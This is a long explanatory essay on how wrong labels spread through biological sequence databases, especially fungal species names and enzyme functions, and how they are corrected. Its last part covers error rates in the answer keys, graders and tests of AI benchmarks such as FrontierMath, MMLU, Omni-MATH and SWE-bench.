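Spelling mistakes can help trace how labels are copied from one record to another. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein records whose descriptions contained "Putaitve" instead of "Putative". Of these, 62 fell into eight families of similar proteins, which suggests that software had copied the misspelling along with the label. However, most of those families came from a single genome project, so some of the copying may have happened within one laboratory's submission.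 Several years later, Goudey's team still found the misspelling in 83 GenBank records and 46 RefSeq records.

A more serious error can be traced by date through fungal records. In May 2010 a genome project released a protein record for *Metarhizium acridum*, a fungus that kills insects. The record appeared to join a protein from the pore of the cell nucleus to an unrelated metabolic enzyme called aconitase. Promponas and colleagues found no evidence that the aconitase part belonged there. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four records for the nuclear-pore protein in other fungi appeared with the description "aconitase". These proteins resemble only the nuclear-pore half of the original, so the person or program that labelled them had matched that half but copied the name of the other.

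Such trails are rare because many records do not say where their labels came from. Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank and found structured information about the label's source in 73%. In about a tenth of those, some 9 million records, the database had removed the cited source or merged it with another. This can happen for harmless reasons such as duplication, so the labels are not necessarily wrong, but they would be hard to reconsider if someone found a mistake at the origin.

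To see how well experiments supported the labels, the team also compared 10.6 million bacterial proteins that had an enzyme classification with proteins classified by experiment. For 19% of the bacterial proteins, the closest match shared less than 35% of its sequence. Some of those labels will be right, but a fungal taxonomist would never accept a species name based on such a distant match.

### Enzymes, where experiments can settle the answer

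Enzyme databases offer a better test of the copying loop than species names do, because a biochemist can establish what an enzyme does. Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, chose 37 well-studied enzyme families, each of which carries out one known reaction. The families belonged to six superfamilies, larger groups whose members share an ancestor and some chemistry but may carry out different reactions. The team collected 7,255 sequences labelled with these 37 functions from four databases and checked whether each label was correct.

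A sequence counted as misannotated if it failed any of four tests. It had to match the general pattern of the superfamily, match the pattern of the particular family, contain the amino acids that the reaction needs, and score above a threshold set for that family. Schnoes's team then searched the literature for experiments that contradicted these results and found only six among 1,155 sequences they had marked as wrong. In a blind trial on 27 newly studied proteins, the method classified 26 correctly.

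In Swiss-Prot, which curators check by hand, average error rates were at or near zero for four of the six superfamilies. Rates were much higher in the other three databases, NR (GenBank's protein collection), TrEMBL and KEGG (a database of metabolic pathways), which relied mostly on automatic labelling or drew on databases that did. Their average rates ranged from a few per cent in one superfamily to over 60% in another. For the enolase superfamily, the rates were 24% in NR and 22% in both TrEMBL and KEGG. For the crotonase superfamily, they were 12% in NR, 32% in TrEMBL and 46% in KEGG. In ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database.

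The similar error rates in the three databases are weak evidence that the problem is widespread, because the databases share many sequences and labels, so the rates are largely measurements of the same material.

Among the relevant sequences in NR, almost none of those deposited in 1993 had been assigned a wrong function, but about 40% of those deposited in 2005 had. Copying would produce such a rise, because later submitters can copy earlier errors. The error rate would also rise if genome projects increasingly deposited proteins that nobody had studied and that had only distant matches. In the model, either *c* or *d* may have risen.

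Schnoes and colleagues found signs that wrong labels had spread from one record to another. For example, one protein labelled as mandelate racemase was almost certainly a different enzyme, and 11 very similar proteins in NR had the same wrong label. When the team plotted the records by year, they saw that isolated early errors were often followed by similar sequences with the same mistake. But the records did not show how each protein got its label, so the team could not establish that copying caused most of the errors.

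About 85% of the wrong labels in NR were too specific for the evidence. Typically, the protein belonged to the right superfamily, but the label named the wrong family within it. A transfer error has the same result, because someone copies a related enzyme's exact reaction when only the general chemistry carries over. Later records can also copy the overly specific label, so the 85% figure does not show how many errors were new rather than copied.

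The 37 families were harder to label than most proteins because each had close relatives that carry out other reactions. Schnoes's team therefore warned against applying its error rates to whole databases, and there is even less reason to apply them to fungal names. The mechanism does apply to fungal names, as does the finding that databases with the same kind of content can have very different error rates depending on how they assign labels.

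Even a curated collection can supply the first error. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a labelling method that gave one bacterial protein the wrong enzyme class with a stated probability of 1. That probability measured only how well the protein agreed with the existing labels. The study traced the mistake to a similar protein that Swiss-Prot had misclassified, and the method gave the right answer after that one record was corrected.

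### Which studies have wrong labels damaged?

Finding a wrong record is much easier than showing that it misled somebody. One of the clearest cases concerns a fungal pathogen, though the error was in the function assigned to an enzyme, not in a species name.

Yeast and some bacteria break down ureidoglycolate with an enzyme that releases urea, while plants use a different enzyme that releases ammonia. Researchers had called the yeast enzyme "ureidoglycolate hydrolase", and in 1992 the international commission that classifies enzymes gave the plant enzyme the same name. In 1993 Swiss-Prot assigned the plant reaction to the yeast protein in a published record. *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase* (Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni, 2013) traces how the error spread. Automatic labelling attached the wrong reaction to thousands of related genes. A team that worked out the structure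 of the bacterial enzyme then repeated the databases' wrong reaction in its paper, and databases later cited that paper as evidence for the reaction.

Percudani's team tested the bacterial enzyme directly and found that it released no ammonia until they added urease, an enzyme that splits urea. The databases had therefore been wrong for about 20 years, although several papers had described the reaction correctly during that time.

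By then the mistake had reached medical mycology. Researchers studying *Coccidioides posadasii*, a fungus that causes a life-threatening lung disease, had proposed that its version of the enzyme helps it produce ammonia in the lungs. They deleted the gene and interpreted the results assuming that the enzyme itself releases ammonia. Percudani and colleagues argued that the results needed reinterpreting, because the enzyme should release urea and because ureidoglycolate also breaks down slowly into urea without it. This slow breakdown might explain why ammonia production in the altered fungus was delayed rather than absent. The mistake damaged the scientific explanation of the results, but the measurements remain usable, and nothing in the case shows that a patient received the wrong treatment.

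A wrong species name had a smaller effect in the fungal genus *Xylodon*. In 2015 the genome of a Korean strain became the 1000 Fungal Genomes Project's representative for *Schizopora paradoxa*, now called *Xylodon paradoxus*. Fernández-López, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Multilocus phylogeny reveals taxonomic misidentification*, compared three stretches of the strain's DNA with those of related fungi and found that it was *X. ovisporus*. The true *X. paradoxus* lives in Europe, so the label had created a false record of the species in East Asia. The error may not have started with a BLAST search, because Korean mycologists had long used the name *paradoxa* for these fungi. Researchers who used the genome to study *X. paradoxus* would have studied the wrong species, but it is unknown how many did.

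Other reports show that a record has the wrong name, but the harm is only presumed. Balakirev (2025), in *Correction of GenBank's taxonomic entry error raises a new issue*, examined four mitochondrial genomes filed under *Neosalanx taihuensis*, a small East Asian salangid fish. The genomes differed from one another by 7% on average, but excluding one that another team had submitted in November 2020 lowered the average to 0.24%. A gene from that genome differed by about 19% from 70 other *N. taihuensis* sequences but by only 0.12% from 25 *N. jordani* sequences, so the fish was almost certainly *N. jordani*.

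Balakirev warned that the record could produce conflicting results in later studies of evolution, and wrote of an explosive spread of incorrect information from such errors. Balakirev named no study that this record had misled, but the risk is real because GenBank had no mitochondrial genome under the name *N. jordani*. Anyone who sequenced another mitochondrial genome from this species and searched for complete genomes would probably have found the wrong name at the top of the results. Correcting the label also gave Balakirev new evidence in a dispute over whether *Neosalanx* should remain a separate genus.

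The mould *Lichtheimia ornata* was fully virulent in the infection experiments described in *Lichtheimia Species Exhibit Differences in Virulence Potential*, yet laboratories had isolated it from patients only twice. A check of GenBank in November 2011 found 11 sequences of the species, three labelled correctly and six labelled as its relative *L. corymbifera*. A hospital laboratory that relied on a BLAST search could therefore have reported the wrong species, which would make *L. ornata* infections seem rarer than they are. The count does not show how often this happened, or whether the correct name would have changed anyone's treatment.

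*Parasites of parasites* gives a similar warning for plant disease research. It reports that 88 of 671 GenBank sequences labelled *Ampelomyces*, a group of fungi that live as parasites on powdery mildews, probably belong to other fungi. Some of these sequences came from living strains in culture collections. A laboratory that orders such a strain for an experiment receives the wrong name with it, even without searching a database. Again, the evidence shows only that material is mislabelled, and any damage to crop protection research is an inference.

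Pop and colleagues conclude that the overall effect of errors on computational biology appears to have been limited. Biologists have worried since the 1990s that automatic labelling would corrupt their databases, yet those databases have supported a great many discoveries since then. Pop's group suggests that errors may cancel out, that the volume of good data may outweigh them, or that careful analysis and follow-up experiments catch them. They add that checking is expensive, that few people have tried to measure the errors systematically, and that machine-learning predictions could make the problem worse.

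The first two reasons work best for scattered errors. Copies of an error repeat the same wrong name, so they do not cancel out, and in the copying model a larger database holds proportionally more of them. Careful checking is the stronger defence and has worked in several of the cases above, but it protects only the names that somebody chooses to check.

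## Who can correct a wrong name, and why do so many remain?

A mycologist who finds a misidentified entry in GenBank usually cannot correct it. Only the people who submitted the record may change the identification, and many of them never do. Anyone else can publish the correction, write to the submitters or enter the right name in UNITE, but the old name may stay in GenBank and appear in later BLAST searches.

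### Changing a GenBank record

The submitter can correct a record with one email. In *Updating Information on GenBank Records* (April 2026), NCBI asks for a table with the record's accession number (its permanent identifier) in one column and the corrected details in others. One table can cover many records, and NCBI accepts revisions at any time.

According to SI Barcode Network's *Updating Existing GenBank Records*, anyone not listed as an author of a sequence must copy an author into the email requesting a change and ask that person to authorise it. If the authors have retired or moved to another field, or if they disagree with the change, the name stays as it is.

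When an owner cannot update a faulty record, the INSDC's status rules allow archive staff to suppress it permanently, and a misidentified organism is one of the listed grounds. Suppression removes the record from text and similarity searches where possible, though anyone with the accession number can still retrieve it. This stops the wrong name from spreading through BLAST, but it also hides the sequence. The mislabelled *Neosalanx* fish genome, for example, was a useful sequence that needed only a new name.

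The archives have good reasons to limit who can change a record. Arita, Karsch-Mizrachi and Cochrane (2020), in *The international nucleotide sequence database collaboration*, explain that the partners accept updates only from the original providers so that credit can be traced. Most life science journals require authors to report accession numbers, so if strangers could overwrite a record, a reader checking an old paper might not find the data it described. Lee (2017), in *Centralization, Fragmentation, and Replication in the Genomic Data Commons*, compares GenBank to a library, where anyone may borrow a book but only its author may revise it. Lee adds that this sense of ownership may encourage researchers to contribute.

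All of this justifies keeping the submitter's name on the record. It is a weaker argument for showing no other name beside it.

### What NCBI's taxonomists can change

NCBI's taxonomists maintain the list of organism names that all three archives use. They deal mainly with names and classification, and much less with whether a specimen was identified correctly. Each species on the list has a permanent number. When a species moves to another genus, the taxonomists change the name attached to its number, and a weekly process updates the records.

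Researchers can ask for such a change. *Taxonomy Identifiers (TaxId) for Biodiversity Genomics* recommends writing to the curators and citing the paper that made the change. Its example is the European peacock butterfly, which keeps one taxonomy identifier even though Linnaeus called it *Papilio io* and later authors have placed it in *Inachis*, *Aglais* and *Nymphalis*.

This works well for outdated names, but it cannot correct a misidentification, because it treats every record under a name alike. For example, taxonomists had merged the name *Hyphodontia tropica* into *Xylodon ovisporus*, but Cho and colleagues found that most of the sequences labelled *H. tropica* belong to *X. flaviporus*. If NCBI's curators applied the merger, those sequences would get a current name but still be misidentified.

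Even simple updates can be slow to appear. Cho and colleagues found many sequences still listed under *Hyphodontia* after taxonomists had moved the species to *Xylodon*. The titles in BLAST results also follow a different update schedule from the organism field in each record, so a search can show an old name after the record has changed.

### The mycologists' request of 2008

In March 2008, *Science* printed a letter with 256 authors who wanted outsiders to be able to annotate GenBank records. Bidartondo, writing for the group in *Preserving Accuracy in GenBank*, said that leaving corrections to a record's original authors was unsustainable because they eventually leave the field. Meanwhile, users were copying the errors into new records.

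The group pointed to museums and herbaria, where a curator who disagrees with the name on a specimen adds a new label and leaves the old one in place. The collection then files the specimen under the new name. The group proposed the same system for GenBank, but said a published, peer-reviewed analysis should support each new annotation.

GenBank already had a separate database for third-party annotations, but the group thought it made matters worse. A user who disagreed with a record had to create a second one with the same sequence and a new annotation. The original carried no warning or link to the correction. External databases could link to GenBank records, but nobody could guarantee that those databases would last.

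NCBI refused. Its director at the time, David Lipman, feared the result would be "chaos", as quoted in EcoliWiki's *Letter to Science about wikifying genome information* (2008). Lee describes NCBI as consistently opposed to letting third parties edit records that belong to their contributors, and reports a wider worry that open editing would gradually erase the original entries and destroy the archive.

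The fear of erasure doesn't apply to the mycologists' request, which was to keep the original name and append to it. Disagreement between experts is a harder problem. For example, the two teams that disagree over *Ganoderma lingzhi* and *G. sichuanense* would both meet the peer-review condition. A record page can display both names, but somebody at GenBank would have to choose the title shown in search results.

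The scientists behind EcoliWiki, a site where biologists could annotate the genes of the bacterium *E. coli*, objected instead that, in their experience, too few people took part in open annotation. They had begun to use supervised undergraduates. GenBank's own third-party database also attracted few submissions, according to Lee. That is weak evidence about mycologists' willingness to take part, because the procedure was awkward and left the wrong record unchanged, and UNITE is a better test.

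### How UNITE builds and names its clusters

UNITE's curators can rename sequences without asking the submitters because they work on a copy of the archive. Filters first remove non-ITS sequences and chimeras from each download. The software then sets duplicates aside, sorts the remaining sequences into rough groups about as broad as a genus, and divides each group into species hypotheses.

It does this by single-linkage clustering, which puts two sequences in the same cluster if a chain of other sequences connects them with no step longer than a set distance. No single distance suits all fungi, so Abarenkov and colleagues repeat the clustering at six distances, from 0.5% to 3% in steps of 0.5%.

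Suppose sequences *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* lie in a row, with gaps of 0.4%, 1.2% and 2.6% between neighbours. At the 0.5% and 1% settings, *A* and *B* share a cluster, and *C* and *D* are each on their own. From 1.5% to 2.5%, *C* joins *A* and *B*. At 3%, all four belong to one species hypothesis. A low setting separates close relatives but may split a variable species, while a high setting keeps that species whole but may merge close relatives.

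Each cluster then needs a representative sequence, which an expert may choose, preferably from a type specimen. UNITE calls an expert's choice the reference sequence, and it anchors the cluster's name. If nobody has chosen one, software picks a representative from the most common sequence type in the cluster. The software names the cluster using the names on all its sequences, giving more weight to those that people have curated.

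Software renames sequences with obviously wrong names and flags subtler conflicts for a person to examine. Specialists who can document their expertise may become curators of a group, such as the chanterelle family, and rename its sequences in a web browser. UNITE checks users' contributions and keeps the original name and every later change, as a herbarium keeps its old labels.

Nilsson and colleagues counted 276,889 third-party annotations in UNITE as of autumn 2018. Only 23,410, about 8%, concerned the organism's name. Far more added the country or the material the fungus came from. Five years later, Abarenkov's team reported over 600,000 annotations, including more than 170,000 name changes, although UNITE had by then expanded from fungi to all organisms with complex cells.

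Not all of those 170,000 changes corrected misidentifications. Some probably replaced "uncultured fungus" with a family name or an old genus with a new one, and the total doesn't show how many of the new names were right. But it does suggest that specialists will rename sequences in large numbers if the procedure is simple, although a few of them working in batches may have made many of the changes.

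### One correction, followed outward

A GenBank record led the Montricher team to report the Asian mushroom *Cibaomyces glutinis* in Switzerland, but the fungus was really *Rhizomarasmius setosus*. If a UNITE curator renamed that record, how far would the correction spread?

UNITE shows the new name with the old one on the page, gives the new name more weight when its software names the cluster, and includes it in later release files. A data-sharing service then passes corrections to the European Nucleotide Archive (ENA), which displays them on the record's page next to the original data. Abarenkov and colleagues contributed more than 4,000 annotations to ENA in this way during 2023. ENA, one of the three archives, therefore now does part of what the mycologists asked for in 2008. UNITE also shares renamed sequences with the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which pools records of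 where species occur.

GenBank's own record would keep the name *Cibaomyces glutinis* until the record's authors agreed to change it. Nilsson and colleagues noted that many databases require the authors' written consent for such changes. GenBank links full-length fungal ITS records to UNITE's pages, so a careful reader could find the correction in a couple of clicks. But a user who looked only at the BLAST results would still see a 100% match to the wrong species.

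Correcting a database entry doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded. Ecologists often identify their sequences using a reference file saved from an earlier UNITE release, and the old name remains until somebody replaces the file. UNITE closes its earlier versions to annotation so that others can reproduce identifications made with them. The archives cannot recall copies. The INSDC states that it cannot control what third parties do with data already released, even when the records are withdrawn because of fraud or missing consent.

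The correction is least likely to reach published papers. Warning every researcher who relied on a record would require knowing who had used it, and Arita and colleagues say that the archives do not track the use of individual sequences. UNITE's system helps a little because each species hypothesis has a permanent identifier. UNITE can find papers that cite the identifier, and readers can use it to look up the cluster years later. Papers that give only a Latin name cannot be traced this way.

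### Errors that UNITE inherits and adds

UNITE starts with the names in the archive, including the wrong ones. Comparing the names within a cluster can expose an isolated error, but not one that every sequence shares. Many clusters have no names to compare. At the 1.5% setting in the 2023 release, 103,928 species hypotheses, or 31%, consisted of a single sequence read by the traditional method.

Clustering can also create errors. *Ganoderma carnosum* and *G. oregonense*, for example, are so similar that even the strictest setting would tend to merge them, and any single species name for the cluster would be wrong for some of its members. Conversely, if one fungus carries different copies of the ITS region in its genome, the copies can fall into separate clusters and look like two species. UNITE's curators watch for this and can choose a wider setting for that group.

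The automatic filters miss some poor sequences, and curators have had to flag more than 13,000 by hand. Curators can also be wrong. The names they assign carry extra weight, so one mistaken annotation could rename a whole cluster, and everyone who downloaded the next release would get the wrong name. The stored history makes the mistake easy to undo once someone notices it.

### Why so few names get checked

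Better editing tools cannot provide the evidence needed to correct a name. The surest way to check one is to examine the voucher specimen, but Renner, Scherz and colleagues (2023) say in *Improving the gold standard in NCBI GenBank and related databases* that there is rarely enough time or money to do this. Many fungal records cite no voucher, and checking even a well-documented specimen can take days.

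Mycology also lacks people trained to identify fungi. *IMA genome-F18*, part of a series announcing new fungal genomes, opens with a re-identification of the *Penicillium* genomes available from NCBI. More than 100 of them had been deposited without the correct species name, even though *Penicillium* is a well-known genus that includes the moulds that produce penicillin and ripen blue cheese. The introduction attributes the problem to a mismatch in skills, since sequencing a genome has become easy but naming the fungus still takes a taxonomist, and many projects don't include one.

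Correcting records also does little for a scientist's career. According to Lee, submitters seldom revise their records because they have moved on to other projects, and universities give little credit for improving other people's. UNITE lists annotators as co-authors of the species hypotheses they work on, which can be cited, but it is doubtful whether an appointments committee would count these alongside journal articles.

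Correct names go out of date as taxonomists split species or move them to other genera. Researchers also deposit sequences under provisional labels before formally describing a species, then forget to tell the archive once they publish its name. Renner and colleagues cite an analysis that found about 1,300 such labels among reptiles alone, and they call updating these names an unsolved problem.

### Reference sequences from type specimens

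Adding records that users can trust may be more practical than repairing all the doubtful ones. A sequence from a type specimen is the obvious choice, because the specimen fixes what the name means. If taxonomists later move the species to another genus, the sequence moves with it.

NCBI does not let submitters label their own sequences as type material. Submitters provide the voucher details and the paper that described the species, and a curator adds the label after checking that the two agree. An outsider can also send this information for someone else's record, which is an exception to the rule against third-party changes. Two of Renner's co-authors did this to update the type information for freshwater dinoflagellates, a group of single-celled algae.

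Fungi are well ahead of animals and plants in this effort. By March 2023, GenBank had type-derived sequences for 21,607 fungal species, about 15% of the roughly 140,000 known. The table compares Renner and colleagues' counts for the main groups with the number of names in the Catalogue of Life, an international checklist. The checklist figures include many synonyms, so the real coverage is higher than the percentages shown.

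| Group | Names in the checklist | Species with a type-derived sequence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True yeasts | 3,381 | 1,203 | 36% |
| Filamentous ascomycetes (most moulds and lichens) | 187,142 | 13,166 | 7% |
| Basidiomycetes (most mushrooms and bracket fungi) | 110,543 | 6,661 | 6% |
| All fungi | 303,640 | 21,607 | 7% |

Yeasts have the highest coverage because they grow in culture and provide plenty of fresh DNA. The type of a mushroom is usually a dried specimen, sometimes very old, and its DNA may be in poor condition. The groups with the lowest coverage therefore include *Ganoderma* and *Xylodon*, which account for many of the known misidentifications.

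RefSeq's curated fungal ITS set is smaller, with more than 16,000 entries in 2023 for about as many species. Users can avoid the mislabelled records by searching only this set, but a fungus whose species is missing from it will match a relative at best. In a search of the whole archive, the type sequence appears among the others. It is more trustworthy than any number of copied names, but only users who recognise its label will know that.

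NCBI is evidently willing to change identifications on a large scale when it has a standard to judge them by. Bacteriology has a fuller set of references, and by early 2023 NCBI's staff had verified 21,000 genomes from bacterial and archaeal type strains and used them to check more than 1.1 million genomes in GenBank. Over 1,800 of these received a different species name. Bacteriologists make such checks easier by depositing a living culture of each new species in at least two public collections, in different countries.

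For fungi, the checks mostly affect new records. NCBI compares incoming ribosomal sequences with references from type material, and if a sequence differs greatly, returns it to the submitter for comment. This should catch contamination and large errors, but it is less likely to catch confusion between close relatives, and it cannot help where no type has been sequenced. Since March 2023 the archives have also required more information about the specimen behind each new sequence. Later taxonomists will be able to use this information to check new records, but the requirement does not fill the gap in older records with no named specimen.

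## How many AI benchmark answers are wrong, and where do the errors come from?

Most AI benchmarks are small enough for someone to check every item, which nobody has done for the fungal databases. Audit results vary even more than the fungal estimates. Audits of two large collections of exam-style questions found faults in 5% to 6% of the items, while a review of one advanced mathematics benchmark changed 42% of its problems. Among items on which every model in a panel is marked wrong, more than half the labels can be wrong.

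These figures count different things. Some count items that a model flagged, and others count items that a person confirmed. Some include questions that nobody could answer as written, even if the answer key is right.

### Answers written by experts

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, and the answer is usually a large number or a symbolic expression that a script compares with the key. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but that second reviews of a random subsample still found errors in about 1 in 20. They compared this with the error rate in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

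Epoch AI later gave 7% as its original estimate of the error rate, and used a similar figure to work out how much of the benchmark was beyond current models. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that 127 runs of various models had together solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Extrapolation suggested that further runs would still leave the total below 70%. Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be cautious, which left 20% too hard for the models of October 2025.

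Faults kept turning up when models did well. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two found in January 2026 in Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. The grading program was at fault on one problem, which five model configurations had in fact solved. Another problem was misstated, so Epoch corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored above 10%. Two solved the corrected version. Epoch also found a misstatement in one of its public sample problems, which several models had been answering correctly as written.

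Epoch then used AI models to help review the whole benchmark. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but people had not yet confirmed them. After a human review, Epoch published a second version on 12 June. The table below shows the changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from them.

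| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The final share of 42% is higher than the third flagged in May, so it must include problems that weren't flagged then. The fault could be in the question, the answer key or the checking script, so fewer than 42% of the keys may have been wrong. Epoch called the errors "small but critical".

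If the error rate was the same when second reviewers checked problems in 2024, they caught only about one faulty problem in eight (5% out of 42%). The comparison is rough because the benchmark has since grown and Tier 4 did not yet exist. Reviewers could easily miss errors because checking a problem properly means solving it, which can take days, and a reviewer who reads the author's solution is likely to follow the author's reasoning. By 2026, models could attempt every problem independently, and reviewers could start with the problems where the models' answers differed from the answer key.

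The new error rate also invalidates the October 2025 calculation, which treated 10% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 as faulty and 20% as too hard, leaving a supposed ceiling of 70%. If 43% were faulty, the faulty share and the ceiling add up to 113%, so either the ceiling was too high or models could match the answer key on some faulty problems.

### What the corrections did to FrontierMath scores

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 17% on the old Tier 4 at its highest reasoning setting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists 32% on the new Tier 4 but doesn't name the setting. Each version has fewer than 50 private problems, so one problem is worth about two percentage points.

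A later model's score appears to have risen even more. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 39.6% on Tier 4. After the revision, the standard GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The two scores are only loosely comparable because the first came from OpenAI's own test suite and the second from Epoch's. But the increase is more striking because the Pro edition is normally the stronger of the two.

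Comparing records across the two versions of FrontierMath would be misleading, because some of the difference is real progress and some comes from corrections to the problems. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored a record 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the old version. When Epoch launched the new version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% and 88%, respectively.

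Rankings can survive a great many errors if the errors affect every model alike. Suppose a share *q* of the problems is faulty at random and no model ever matches a faulty key. A model that solves a share *a* of the sound problems then scores

*a*(1 − *q*)

Two models that solve 88% and 75% of the sound problems would score 55% and 47% if *q* were 38%. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8, which is about four problems in a set of 48. Models with closer scores would be much harder to tell apart.

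Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100% on the revised Tier 4. Few of those problems can still have wrong answer keys, unless the model made the same mistakes as the problem writers.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 questions from many academic fields, also relied on expert authors and kept questions that leading models had failed. Reviewers did not have to verify an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

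In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used a literature-searching model to check the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Human experts reviewed a sample of the results. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus about four percentage points. The benchmark's builders then organised their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

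The two reviews covered slightly different questions and used different standards. A defensible answer can conflict with one published paper, and an expert can disagree with a correct answer. Even the lower figure is well above the error rate for most exam-based benchmarks, but it applies only to these subjects, which FutureHouse chose because its staff could check them.

### Keys copied from exams and competitions

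MMLU, for years the standard test of a language model's general knowledge, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected them from practice exams and other material on the web, so most of the answers come from whoever wrote the original exam. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had people re-examine a sample from every subject, and released the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the questions examined had one.

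The average error rate for MMLU includes unclear questions and questions with two defensible answers, as well as wrong answer keys. It is about twice the 3.3% average that Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 for ten older test sets, mostly of images. The MMLU average is a poor guide to the error rate in any one subject, just as the overall error rate in *Ganoderma* is a poor guide to the rate in *G. zonatum*.

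Exam keys can also be out of date before they are copied into a benchmark. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, gives an example from ArabicMMLU, where the answer marked correct is that NATO has 15 members. NATO has 32 members and last had 15 in 1982. In another test set, the reference solution to an arithmetic question has the wrong number of coins. A third set, on Arab culture, has an item with three equally plausible options, only one of which is marked correct.

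The developers of Jais 3 used three language models to check every item in 15 Arabic benchmark sets and removed the 5.3% that all three flagged. Requiring agreement should reduce the number of sound items removed, but a flawed item stays in if even one model fails to flag it. The developers released the removed items, so Arabic speakers can check the decisions.

Copying questions from competitions can lose information that the answer key depends on. Omni-MATH has 4,428 olympiad-level maths problems gathered from the web. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mathematician with doctoral-level training went through the whole set twice. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%), many only to fix formatting, and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for comparison with a single exact answer.

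The tagged problems include 61 that involve an image, 115 that require a proof and 54 that require an estimate. Another 25, including duplicates and empty questions, could not be repaired. A few problems have more than one tag. One problem was to find the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the figure was missing. GPT-5's response was a request for the diagram, which received no credit. The answer in the key, 23, was correct for the original question.

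So neither 14.6% nor 5.6% is a rate of wrong answers. The mathematician did not set out to check the answers, but the team later found some wrong ones when it compared two automatic graders. The graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's replies, and people checked a sample of 100 of these and found 11 wrong or incomplete answers in the key. If the sample is typical, the 338 disagreements include about 37 such answers, or 0.9% of the 4,181 untagged problems. The true figure is probably higher, because the graders don't disagree when both follow a wrong answer in the key.

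One incomplete answer concerns the pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and the same pairs reversed. But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5's answer covers every case.

### Graders and tests that reject correct answers

A benchmark score can be wrong even when the answer key is correct. Omni-MATH came with an automatic grader, a language model called Omni-Judge, which decides whether a reply means the same as the answer in the key. Ballon and colleagues compared it with GPT-5 mini. When they excluded the faulty problems in their sample, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where the two graders disagreed. It sometimes failed to recognise that two fractions were equal.

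These mistakes affected some models more than others. On the hardest problems, the choice of grader changed one model's score by 12 points and others' by much less. When GPT-5 mini did the grading, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place. This is the grading equivalent of systematic label noise, so adding more questions would not remove it.

Programming benchmarks grade code by running tests on it. SWE-bench uses real problem reports from open-source software, and a model passes if its repair satisfies the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own repair. They wrote those tests to protect their software rather than to accept every valid repair. For example, a test may require a function name that isn't in the problem report, so a repair that uses a different name fails.

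For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might unfairly reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI deliberately used the most severe rating, which made these figures higher. OpenAI then selected 500 tasks for a cleaner benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

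In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped using that benchmark too. Its engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 of them (59.4%). The tests were too specific in 35.5% of the audited tasks, and checked for features that the description never requested in another 18.8%. At least 16% of the 500 "verified" tasks were therefore flawed. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, because o3 passed those more consistently, which shows that their tests accept at least some solutions.

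### Labels from crowd workers, rules and models

ImageNet's builders searched the web for pictures of each category and paid online workers to confirm that the pictures showed it. A worker asked whether a photograph shows a particular breed of dog may well accept a similar breed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used two later rounds of human labelling to measure the errors in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images researchers use for testing.

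In the first, ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around each object they noticed. Judged against these annotations, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, meaning the named object is not in the picture. In the second, ReaL, people accepted or rejected categories that models had proposed, and 15.7% of the original labels are wrong. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. Another 30% of the images contain several labelled objects. Guo counted these as correct, but someone who expects a single right answer could call them ambiguous, which would raise the share of problem images from 11% to about 41%.

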